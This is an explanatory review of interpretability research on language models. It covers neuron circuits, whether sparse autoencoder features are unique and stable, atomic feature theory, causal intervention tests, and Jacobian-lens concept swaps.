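Neurons might give a compact account of how a model produces a particular answer, even if they are hard to interpret individually. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers measured this preference, m, as the difference between the model's scores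 for the two verbs.

To test a circuit for this behaviour, Arora and colleagues kept its components running normally and fixed every other component at its average value. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(everything else) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the preference that remains when every component is at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour alone. Despite the name, its completeness should be 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to produce the behaviour. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 and m(nothing) is 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and everything else gives 0.4, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.1. The second number would reveal a backup mechanism that the circuit had missed.

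The researchers compared several ways of dividing the model into components. MLP activations are the values of the neurons just after the activation function. MLP outputs are what the layer adds to the residual stream after multiplying those values by a matrix. SAE features came from dictionaries eight times as wide as the layers they described. For each kind, the researchers estimated every component's effect on m from 300 pairs of sentences, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural. They put the components with the largest effects in the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs. They counted a neuron separately at each word position.

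Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar performance. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the activation function gives the activations a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. The result fits that explanation well, but the matrix that maps activations to outputs also changes the number of coordinates, so the two differ by more than a rotation. Rotating the activations would be a more direct test.

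The comparison with SAE features depended on how the researchers estimated each component's effect. With Integrated Gradients, which moves a component's value in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other and averages its influence along the way, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The researchers then used RelP, which holds parts of the nonlinear steps fixed, such as the attention weights, and estimates every effect in a single pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the advantage of SAE features disappeared. The researchers used RelP only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits on the original model. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits were also much smaller with activations than with outputs.

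An earlier finding that circuits built from neurons are large and unwieldy may partly reflect a poor method of choosing the neurons. For this behaviour at least, a sparse causal description exists in the model's own neurons and can be found without training a dictionary.

### What the neurons in a circuit respond to

The agreement test uses a few sentence patterns, so a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and something unrelated could pass as a plural detector. Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions to examine neurons in one of their circuits. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 looks fairly easy to interpret, since it responds to plural nouns in several languages. Neuron 725 in layer 19 is harder, because its positive values are linked to chemical production processes and its negative values to French verbs such as "pourrait" ("could"). The automatic description may be wrong, but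 the circuit's high score doesn't depend on it.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked 23 neurons with helpful descriptions from 257 with large effects, and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions. But a neuron can help produce the right answer without representing the concept in that answer. One neuron in the group that promotes "Austin" appears to respond to words ending in "un".

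*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measures how much neurons mix concepts, compared with the features of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate an MLP's output from its input. The paper uses an automated test of how easily one can distinguish the inputs that activate one feature from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the test included weaker ones. People usually label a neuron by looking only at its top examples, which can therefore make it seem to have one meaning.

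Many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations, though they were much rarer in early layers. Other concepts had no dedicated neuron. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, then checked whether each activated most strongly on that phrase. About 76% of the features did, but almost none of the neurons did.

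When one Gemma model had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, and none was specific to that colour. The transcoder had features for "red" that combined two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents concepts that appear only in the transcoder.

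## Does sparsity pick out a unique set of directions?

The transcoder features for "red" each combined two to four neurons. There are endless other ways to combine a layer's neurons, and an SAE favours those that describe each activation vector with only a few coefficients. If only one set of directions does this well, sparsity could settle which directions count as features, even in a residual stream, where the network's function singles out none. If many sets do it about equally well, the choice between them comes from the method rather than the network.

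### Why sparsity can fix directions

Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents two properties along perpendicular directions. Their strengths, s₁ and s₂, vary independently, and each follows the same bell curve centred on zero. The probability density of a pair of strengths is then proportional to

e^(−s₁²/2) × e^(−s₂²/2) = e^(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The activation vectors form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so no method can recover the two original directions from it. Looking for uncorrelated directions doesn't help, because every perpendicular pair is uncorrelated. Autoencoders without an activation function leave a similar freedom. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, note that training one to reconstruct its input determines which subspace it keeps, but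 not which directions it uses within that subspace.

Now suppose that each property is absent 90% of the time. Then 81% of inputs have neither property, 18% have exactly one, and 1% have both. About 95% of the non-zero activation vectors lie on two lines, and a plot of them looks like a cross. If we describe the same vectors with axes turned by 45 degrees, every vector on the cross needs two coefficients instead of one, and the average number of non-zero coefficients rises from 0.2 to 0.38. A method that minimizes the number of non-zero coefficients would select the original axes. The lines don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than dimensions, so the same method might also find features in superposition.

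### A unique code and a unique dictionary

Given a dictionary, the code of an activation vector is its list of coefficients. Whether that code is unique depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them equals zero although the weights are not all zero. If D is the dictionary and codes may have at most K non-zero coefficients, the condition for a unique code is

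spark(D) > 2K.

To see why, suppose two such codes, z and z′, gave the same vector. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2K non-zero entries and any 2K directions are linearly independent, z − z′ must be zero, so the codes are the same.

The triangle of directions for "dog", "indoors" and "at night" has a spark of three, because any two are independent but all three add up to zero. Codes with one non-zero coefficient are therefore unique. With two they may not be, since "dog" plus "indoors" is the same vector as minus "at night". (Requiring coefficients to be zero or positive, as a standard SAE does, removes this particular ambiguity.)

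A unique code does not guarantee a unique dictionary, because the data must also contain enough different combinations of features. If every photograph in a collection shows a dog in a room, with both properties at equal strength, all the activation vectors lie on one line. A dictionary with the single direction "dog indoors" fits them as well as one with separate directions for "dog" and "indoors", and more sparsely. Wang and colleagues prove a recovery theorem that assumes the spark condition but does not require varied combinations. As stated, the theorem would apply to a data set with a single activation vector, which cannot determine a whole dictionary.

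A stable dictionary also doesn't guarantee that a given input will always use the same entries. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but use different entries for some inputs. They also trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using different random seeds and so different starting weights. After they paired up the entries of two SAEs, the average cosine similarity of the paired directions was 0.81, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But for a typical input, only 40% of the entries active in either SAE were active in both. Allowing negative coefficients raised the similarity to 0.87 and the overlap to 63%.

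Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique. The SAE must reconstruct its inputs accurately, the entries active on any two inputs must be close to perpendicular, and the data must contain varied combinations and strengths. On artificial data, an SAE with a more powerful encoder came close to uniqueness, with up to 99.7% overlap in active entries. On Pythia, the same design reconstructed the activations better than a standard SAE, but the overlap was only 37.5%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the remaining obstacle, since training may stop at different solutions.

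### Different seeds find different features

The best-known evidence against a unique dictionary comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest coefficients for each input and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising large coefficients.

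An SAE's entries have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing. They paired the entries once by their encoder weights, which determine when an entry is active, and once by their decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs with about 131,000 entries each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their entries. Two with about 33,000 entries each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42%. The share of entries with a counterpart grew only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the entries in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

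Many of the unmatched entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An automatic test rated that description highly, but the second SAE had no similar entry. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

The overlap also depended on how they trained the SAEs. It fell as the dictionary grew and as k increased, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with the older penalty on large coefficients overlapped more than TopK SAEs. A low overlap therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks a unique set of features. SAE training is non-convex, so it can end in many different solutions, some of which may be worse than others.

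### Splitting, composition and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its entries. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three features replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied the effect of size more systematically. They asked whether SAEs find features that are unique, complete and atomic, meaning indivisible. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and used a method they call stitching, in which they inserted entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

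Some entries from the larger SAE improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions when inserted, so they carried information the smaller one lacked. For example, an entry for the phrase "make sure" appeared in the SAE with 1,536 entries but had no counterpart in the one with 768. Other inserted entries made the reconstructions worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already represented, but they could replace its similar entries. A larger SAE therefore contains both new features and new versions of the smaller one's features.

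Some of these new versions resembled several of the smaller SAE's entries at once. Leask and colleagues explain this using the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough to describe every picture, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine entries can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. The codes are then sparser, but the dictionary no longer has an entry for "blue".

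To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, with 2,304 entries, on the directions of a first SAE with 49,152. The second SAE used about four entries to describe each direction. For "Einstein", these included entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the entries used for a direction, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time. But the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The overlap between "Einstein" and "scientist" or "Germany" also doesn't prove that the network builds "Einstein" from them.

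A related problem is feature absorption. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues found that an entry for words beginning with S could fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific entry for "short" activated instead. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the usual sparsity penalty makes this almost unavoidable.

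Suppose a network represents every dog with a direction w₁ and adds a perpendicular direction w₂ for labradors. If an SAE learns w₁ and w₂, a labrador has two coefficients of 1, and the penalty is 2. If the SAE instead replaces w₂ with a direction halfway between w₁ and w₂, a labrador needs only that new entry, with a coefficient of 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41. Both dictionaries have two entries and reconstruct every dog perfectly, but in the one with the lower penalty, the "dog" entry has a coefficient of 0 for labradors. The same replacement would not work for "dog" and "indoors", because an empty room needs the "indoors" direction without "dog".

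More generally, Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary of this kind, if one entry is active only when another is, the two must point in the same direction. Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of entries in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, using text like its training data, and every pair met this condition. So if an SAE has no entry that covers all dogs, the penalty may be the only reason, and the network could still represent dogs in general.

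Dorrell also asks whether splitting ever ends. When a weighted sum of unit-length directions reconstructs an activation vector, the coefficients must add up to at least the vector's length. A single direction pointing the same way as the vector reaches that minimum, so if the dictionary is wide enough, one optimal solution has a separate direction for every data point. Under this penalty, enlarging the dictionary doesn't have to lead towards a final list of features.

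### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They start from an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis, which they postulate for the vector f(x) that a language model produces for a text x:

f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of A are the M feature directions, which they call atomic, and z(x) lists the features' strengths. Strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any text. The postulate also requires that

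‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This implies the spark condition, since Av can't be zero unless v is. It also ensures that a small change in f(x) can't correspond to a huge change in the strengths.

The uniqueness theorem also requires a condition called richness. For any K atomic features, the strengths they have in texts where no other feature is present must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. If K is 2, the strengths must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin. "Blue" and "square" would fail if each were always either fully present or absent, because every blue square would then lie on one line, and a single "blue square" entry could describe them all. If some pictures are faintly blue with a sharp square and others are deep blue with a vague one, no single direction fits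 them all.

The theorem compares the atomic dictionary with any rival that describes every f(x) exactly and also satisfies the condition on γ. If z is rich, the rival must be identical to the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, whenever one of the following is true:

- It has the same number of entries and the same limit K on how many are active.
- It has a lower limit on how many are active.
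- It has fewer entries, and its limit is less than 2K.

So no dictionary can describe the same vectors with fewer active entries, and a smaller dictionary sometimes requires at least twice as many. Earlier uniqueness results compared only dictionaries of the same size with the same limit on active entries.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with someone who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, the person might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a dictionary entry and shortens each description by a word. But describing a tree alone then takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once the scenes vary.

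Strictly, no finite set of texts can satisfy richness when K is 2 or more, because finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines. Richness also requires every combination of K features to occur, so it excludes pairs of features such as "the text is in French" and "the text is in German" if a text has only one language. The theorem is best understood as describing an ideal case, in which features vary freely and in every combination.

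### Common features first

The uniqueness theorem assumes a perfect description, but real SAEs are too small to include every feature and leave some error. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the proportion of texts that contain atomic feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of these proportions for all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m entries recovers feature i if

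pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The dictionary need not be the best possible one, but its error must be within a constant factor of the minimum. It must also use the correct K. As for the data, any two features must sometimes occur apart, and the strengths of the features present must spread over their whole range.

As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries recover more features, starting with the most common. But if the proportions fall with the square of a feature's rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as common as the first, the number of features that the theorem guarantees grows only with √m. Making the dictionary 32 times larger, from 4,096 to 131,072 entries, would then raise that number less than sixfold. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

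A third theorem covers features such as "dog" and "labrador", where "dog" is present whenever "labrador" is. The directions are not unique, because we can subtract some of the "dog" direction from the "labrador" direction and make up for it by increasing the "dog" coefficient. But the theorem guarantees that, for each feature, a large enough dictionary has an entry that is active on nearly the same inputs as the feature.

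This seems to contradict Dorrell, whose optimal dictionaries never contain such a pair, but the two theories define "sparse" differently. Dorrell studies a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, so every additional coefficient increases the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active entries, so a labrador can activate both "dog" and "labrador" without penalty if the limit allows it. The definition of sparsity can therefore determine whether a dictionary includes a general concept.

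### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries, on vectors from 90 million texts.

If larger dictionaries add rarer features to the common ones, the features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 at every larger size. Matching entries by the inputs on which they were active, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

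SAEs trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on five collections of text, and any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Four of the collections were parts of the fifth, so some pairs had texts in common. But similar data can't be the whole explanation, because principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, usually gave almost no matches between the same collections and never more than 15%.

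Finally, large SAEs should contain both general and specific features. The researchers looked for entries that matched known hierarchies, such as cities within regions, species within larger groups, and words beginning with "ab" within words beginning with "a". On average, every level of each hierarchy had its best match in an SAE with at least 65,536 entries.

Some general features disappeared in SAEs of intermediate size and returned in larger ones. In an SAE with 512 entries, one entry responded to 88–99% of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 entries, the entry that best matched "begins with a" responded to only 24–39% of these words, and separate entries covered the rest. With 131,072 entries, a general entry responded to 93–98% of them, alongside the specific entries.

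Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", directions that mix several atomic ones. An SAE with room for one entry does best with a mixture that covers the whole family. With two, it can have one entry for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", but none for pets in general. With three, it can have a separate entry for each of "pet", "dog" and "cat".

This is the opposite of Leask and colleagues' account, in which entries in large SAEs are combinations of simpler ones, as in "Einstein". Peng and colleagues interpret the mixtures as a sign that the SAE has too few entries or too low a limit on how many can be active at once. One entry in a Gemini SAE of size 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had separate entries for each.

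The number of active entries, k, may matter more than the size of the dictionary. The largest SAEs had a k of 128, while the smallest had 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the larger k, the general "a" feature no longer disappeared. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues kept about 40 entries active at almost every size, and this limit may have caused them to combine features throughout. But nobody knows the correct k for a real model, and without an independent way to find it, a researcher could explain away any unwanted combination by saying that k was too low.

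### Do the 30% and 70% figures conflict?

The results of Paulo and Belrose and of Peng and colleagues sound contradictory, but they measure different things.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | An MLP in Llama 3 8B | Vectors for whole texts from two embedding models |
| Comparison | Two SAEs with about 131,000 entries and different seeds | An SAE with 4,096 entries and each of five larger ones |
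| Rule for a match | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | Similarity of decoder directions at least 0.7 |
| Share that match | 30% | About 70% |
| Number that match | About 39,000 | About 2,900 |

The 2,900 persistent directions would fill only about 2% of an SAE with 131,000 entries. Even if all of them reappeared with every seed, the other 98% could vary widely. We should expect this from the recovery principle, which guarantees only the most common features, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, though trained on different texts, and their range of 26–59% included figures close to 30%.

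The stricter rule probably explains some of the difference, and the choice of model could explain more of it. One vector for a whole text may be easier to divide into topics than the output of an MLP at a single word. To separate these explanations, someone could train large SAEs with different seeds on both kinds of activation and apply both rules to each pair.

Paulo and Belrose found that raising k, the limit on the number of active entries, made SAEs agree less. This result fits the atomic theory less well, because if low limits cause unstable mixtures, raising k should make SAEs agree more. Perhaps k was already above the correct value in their experiments, but that is a guess.

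The figures support a modest version of the theory. Sparse methods repeatedly find a core of common features, but most of a large dictionary may depend on the random seed. That this core recurs is also weaker evidence for atoms than for regularity in general, because any prominent cluster of similar texts could produce a direction that many SAEs find.

### Unstable features in shared subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 entries and a different seed. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

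Unstable features mattered much less to the model. The researchers removed stable features from an SAE's reconstructions, then removed four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstructions and the model's predictions far more. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions of them contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

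Individual unstable directions rarely reappeared, but they occupied a similar subspace in each run. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the directions they found in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most three, while each artificial vector combined eight features. SAEs could therefore find the plane without agreeing on directions within it, much as with the round Gaussian cloud.

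This explanation is less certain for GPT-2, because the unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, and two subspaces that large overlap considerably even by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way. But if many do, a researcher could still make claims about the subspace without making claims about any one direction in it.

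Their control experiment is evidence that the stable features of the trained GPT-2 reflect something the model learned, and not just its architecture or the SAE's training method. SAEs can find directions in any data, including the activations of a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic descriptions of those directions can score well. But few of the random model's features were stable across seeds.

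Stability doesn't show that a feature is correct, though. SAEs with the older penalty were by far the most stable, with 81% stable features and 0.3% unstable ones, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK SAEs with about the same number of active entries. According to Dorrell, the older penalty also makes an optimal dictionary break up hierarchies, so these SAEs could all make the same mistake about labradors, and that mistake would look stable.

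### If features are not sparse

The atomic theory's conclusions depend on its postulate, especially its assumption of sparsity. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied simplified SAEs, without offsets or a penalty, on artificial features in superposition. They proved that these SAEs recover the true features uniquely when the features are so sparse that almost every input has at most one. When several are present, even an optimal SAE can fail to recover them.

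One of their examples labels the three directions of the same triangle "dog", "indoors" and "at night". If the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, an optimal SAE of this kind gives 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of the three properties. A better encoder couldn't fully solve the problem. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give exactly the same activation vector as the true strengths, and the vector doesn't determine which set is true.

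Features that are present most of the time cause a different distortion. Dorrell considers data that vary along a single line. If the value is at its minimum for more than half of the inputs, the optimal dictionary has one entry. Otherwise it has two entries pointing in opposite directions, although there is only one underlying property. Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues had found such pairs in Gemma 2 in 2025, and the pairs disappeared when the SAE could use negative coefficients. The number of features counted from the entries would therefore depend on whether the SAE allows negative coefficients.

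### If features are not linear

Some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which is hard to describe as a sum of separate atoms. An SAE can cover the circle with two pairs of opposite directions, seven directions, or more. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds may use straight lines to approximate such a shape in different ways, so they would learn different directions even if each one worked well.

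Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are consistent with their theory, because the sum of several atomic features can trace a curve if the features' strengths rise and fall together in a regular pattern. They found small sets of SAE features that reproduce the curved arrangements of dates and colours. This shows that atoms could produce the curves, but other sets of directions might do so equally well. The recovery principle also doesn't apply in such cases, because it requires the strengths to spread over their whole range, and on a curve one strength largely determines the others. If the theory can accommodate every curved shape in this way, the shapes can't count as evidence for it.

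### If features always occur together

Peng and colleagues accept that nobody can separate two features that are always present together. If the features' strengths also stay in a fixed proportion, the activations lie along a single direction, as with "dog" and "dog or wolf" in texts that never mention wolves. If the strengths vary separately, the activations span a plane, but any two directions in that plane with all the data between them can describe the data with non-negative coefficients.

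Features that sometimes occur apart can still be difficult to separate. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a dictionary is identifiable if each input has few features, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and features seldom occur together. For n features, the proof requires that the proportion of one feature's occurrences that also contain any particular other feature be far below 1/√n. They treat a dictionary that splits a feature into several parts as equivalent to the original if the parts combine to restore its direction.

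In an experiment with 256 artificial features, for which this threshold is about 6%, recovery fell sharply as the proportion approached it. For a million features the threshold would be 0.1%, and "dog" surely occurs with "pet" more often than that. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, and Peng and colleagues' recovery principle allows much more co-occurrence. But that principle assumes that training has already found a nearly optimal dictionary, whereas Chen and colleagues also prove that a particular training procedure can find the features.

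## Do causal tests pick out the directions that matter?

An SAE uses only a layer's activation vectors, so it can find a direction that has no effect on the rest of the network. A causal test measures effects on the later layers. In the causal sense of "privileged", a direction matters if moving the activation vector along it systematically changes what the network does.

### How an intervention works

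Take the two-neuron layer with activation vector h = (d, i), and suppose the later layers turn it into two labels, "dog" or "no dog" and "indoors" or "outdoors". To test a direction v of length one, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Run the network on a photograph of a dog in a field and record the activation vector, h₁ = (1, 0).
2. Run it on a photograph of an empty room and pause at the same layer, where h₂ = (0, 1).
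3. Replace the component of h₂ along v with the component of h₁ along v, which gives h′ = h₂ + (v·h₁ − v·h₂)v.
4. Let the later layers continue from h′ and read off the new labels.

| Direction v | Altered vector h′ | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | dog, indoors |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | no dog, outdoors |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | no dog, indoors (no change) |
| (0.71, −0.71) | (1, 0) | dog, outdoors |

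Moving along the direction (1, 0) changes only the "dog" label, while moving along (0.71, −0.71) changes both labels. If we rotate the layer, the "dog" direction rotates with it, and the same swap still turns an empty room into a room with a dog. A causal test can therefore single out a direction even in a residual stream, where the network's function doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of photographs because a single pair is weak evidence. They also write down an algorithm that the network might be using and, for each swap, make the corresponding change to one of the algorithm's variables. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

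### Many explanations pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained one, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself, without the other neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 readings, an average of about 536 per circuit, not counting those that merely exchanged 0 and 1.

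There are many ways to compute XOR. For example, you can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or you can check whether either input is 1 without the other. Méloux and colleagues also took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate results. They found 159 ways to assign these results to neurons with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

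Some of these explanations could be true together. If one neuron computes "and" and a neuron in the next layer carries a copy of the result, it is correct to locate the result in either neuron. It is less plausible that the network runs two different algorithms, although a network with spare neurons might. Apart from the noise the researchers added, XOR has only four possible inputs, so few swaps could distinguish between the explanations.

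The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers, but the effect levelled off at about four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

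A stricter test would exclude some of these. A circuit passed if it could reproduce the output by itself, which doesn't rule out a second circuit elsewhere that can do the same. The completeness score that Arora and colleagues used for circuits of neurons would reveal the second circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should causally justify whatever an explanation leaves out. They doubt that a preference for small circuits would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

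### When any network matches any algorithm

The search for placements considered only groups of neurons, but a variable may lie along directions that mix many neurons. So researchers often apply a reversible map φ to the activation vector, swap some of the new coordinates, and map back with φ⁻¹. If φ is a rotation, this is the test of directions described above. But causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, doesn't require φ to be linear.

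Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ is unrestricted, then under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some φ matches the two perfectly. Passing the test is then not evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The assumptions include that different inputs give different activation vectors, and that the layer can lead to every possible output.

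The dog layer shows how a map can create a match. Suppose the network decides on the label "dog" by reading d. A rival algorithm first computes x, which is 1 if exactly one of "dog" and "indoors" is true, and works out "dog" from x and i. Let φ exchange the points for an empty room, (0, 1), and a dog in a room, (1, 1), and leave the two outdoor points where they are. The first new coordinate now equals x in all four cases, and the second is still i. Swapping the first new coordinate between any two photographs changes the network's label exactly as the rival algorithm predicts, although only the map computes x.

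No linear map can do this. If it leaves (0, 0) and (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), it has to move (1, 1) to (2, 1).

Sutter and colleagues got the same kind of false match in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models with random weights with 100% accuracy, and could also match it to small trained models that couldn't do the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the map's complexity seems to contain information about what the model has learned. But the researchers know of no principled rule for how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy.

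Restricting φ to linear maps makes the test informative again, because a linear map can fail. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. The test can't establish this, and the circular arrangement of weekdays gives some reason to doubt it. The restriction doesn't make explanations unique either. Méloux and colleagues used only placements on groups of neurons, with no mixing of directions, and still found 159 of them.

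### Directions defined by words

One can also start from the model's output, rather than from an algorithm, and ask which directions affect it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic study that calls certain directions "mechanistically privileged", does this with the Jacobian lens.

The lens measures how far a nudge to the residual stream moves the final layer's vector. If the nudge is small, its effect is approximately linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. For nudges at layer ℓ and token position t, the lens uses the average

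J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. Averaging favours effects that a direction has in general over those it has in one particular context.

The model multiplies its final vector by a matrix W_U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is therefore the direction in layer ℓ that raises the score of one token, such as "spider". If we rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, these directions rotate too, so they don't depend on the axes in which the model is stored, unlike the coordinates with extreme values.

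There are more tokens than dimensions, and the token directions together may span the whole residual stream. The Anthropic researchers therefore define the "J-space" as all vectors formed by adding non-negative amounts of at most k token directions, where k is usually 25 or less. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, points out that this isn't a vector space, despite the name, because the sum of two vectors in it may need more than k directions.

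### What happened when researchers swapped concepts

To swap two concepts, the Anthropic researchers measured how much of each token direction an activation vector contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answered 8. After a swap of "spider" and "ant", it answered 6, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, the swap produced the matching answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

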